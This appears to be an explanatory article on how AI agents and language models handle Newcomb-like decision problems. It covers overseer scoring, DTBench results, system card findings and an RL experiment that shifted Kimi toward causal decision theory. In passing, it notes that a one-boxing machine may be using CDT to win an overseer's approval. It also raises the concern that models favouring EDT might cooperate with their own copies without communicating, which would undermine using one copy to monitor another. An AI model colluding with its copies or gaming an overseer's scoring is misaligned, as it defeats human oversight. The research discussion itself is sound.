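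Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent got. She then scores the agent by that amount, so her decision theory doesn't affect the score, and the agent chooses according to its own decision theory.

Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If she uses EDT, she scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. Even a causal agent will then take one box, because its choice causes the score. If she uses CDT, she assumes the same chance of a full box either way and scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one, so even an evidential agent takes both.

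| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

Once the causal overseer has seen the agent take one box, she agrees that it has probably won the million. But scoring it accordingly would teach it to take one box, which she considers the wrong choice, so to teach it to take both she has to give a score she thinks is inaccurate.

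Oesterheld separates which decision theory we want an AI to follow from which one a given design makes it follow. His results concern the second question, and they show that we can't always infer an agent's own reasoning from its choice. For example, a machine that takes one box may be using CDT to get approval from an overseer who uses evidential reasoning. His proofs assume that the agent already has a model of the world and makes a single choice, so they don't cover how it would learn.

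### What language models answer

Researchers can ask a language model directly which boxes it would take. The most detailed test is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, 407 of them, including questions about what a particular theory recommends, have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of these right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the factual questions right.

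Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that models with a better understanding of decision theory agree with EDT more often. Giving a model more computation for each answer increased both its understanding and its agreement with EDT. Anthropic tracks this partly because models that favour EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

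The apparent preference for EDT may be a preference for FDT. Anthropic found 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that they disagreed, and it followed FDT in 10 of those. These counts rely on the model's judgement of what FDT recommends, because the dataset has no expert answers for FDT.

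In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, people who worked on the benchmark confirm that EDT and FDT nearly always agree on its questions. They warn that some questions also measure other things. One question asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as agreeing with CDT, but a supporter of EDT might also think no warning was necessary.

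Models may also be repeating what they have read. Anthropic prints part of a transcript about a blackmailer who is a perfect predictor. An agent who has received his letter and pays $100 million can infer that there is no scandal, while one who refuses can infer that there is a scandal, which will cost $150 million. EDT recommends paying, and CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't prevent the scandal. Mythos 5 refused, but in its reasoning it also recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted the answer they defend. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal poll in which the models all chose one box, and suggests that they may have picked up this view from people who write about decision theory online.

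Training can change these views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* trained the model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

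Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Cooperating answers get an average reward of −0.07 and defecting answers get 1.07, so training makes defection more likely. Training keeps favoring defection even though each answer would get 1 if all of them cooperated and nothing if all of them defected. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this training method, but the method creates the same pressure toward defection, because defecting gets a higher reward than cooperating for any fixed policy.

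Kimi's stated opinions changed too. After 70 training steps, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers chose a setting where the effect would be easy to produce. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on such exact copies of the problem, and the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents. For comparison, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, and each chose FDT all 100 times.

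This unanimity would be better evidence for FDT if the models' answers came from good, independent reasoning. But the models were probably trained on many of the same arguments, and Kimi's answers moved towards CDT after training that rewarded it for defecting, not for being right about decision theory. A model might still produce a new argument about Newcomb's problem, which philosophers could assess on its merits.
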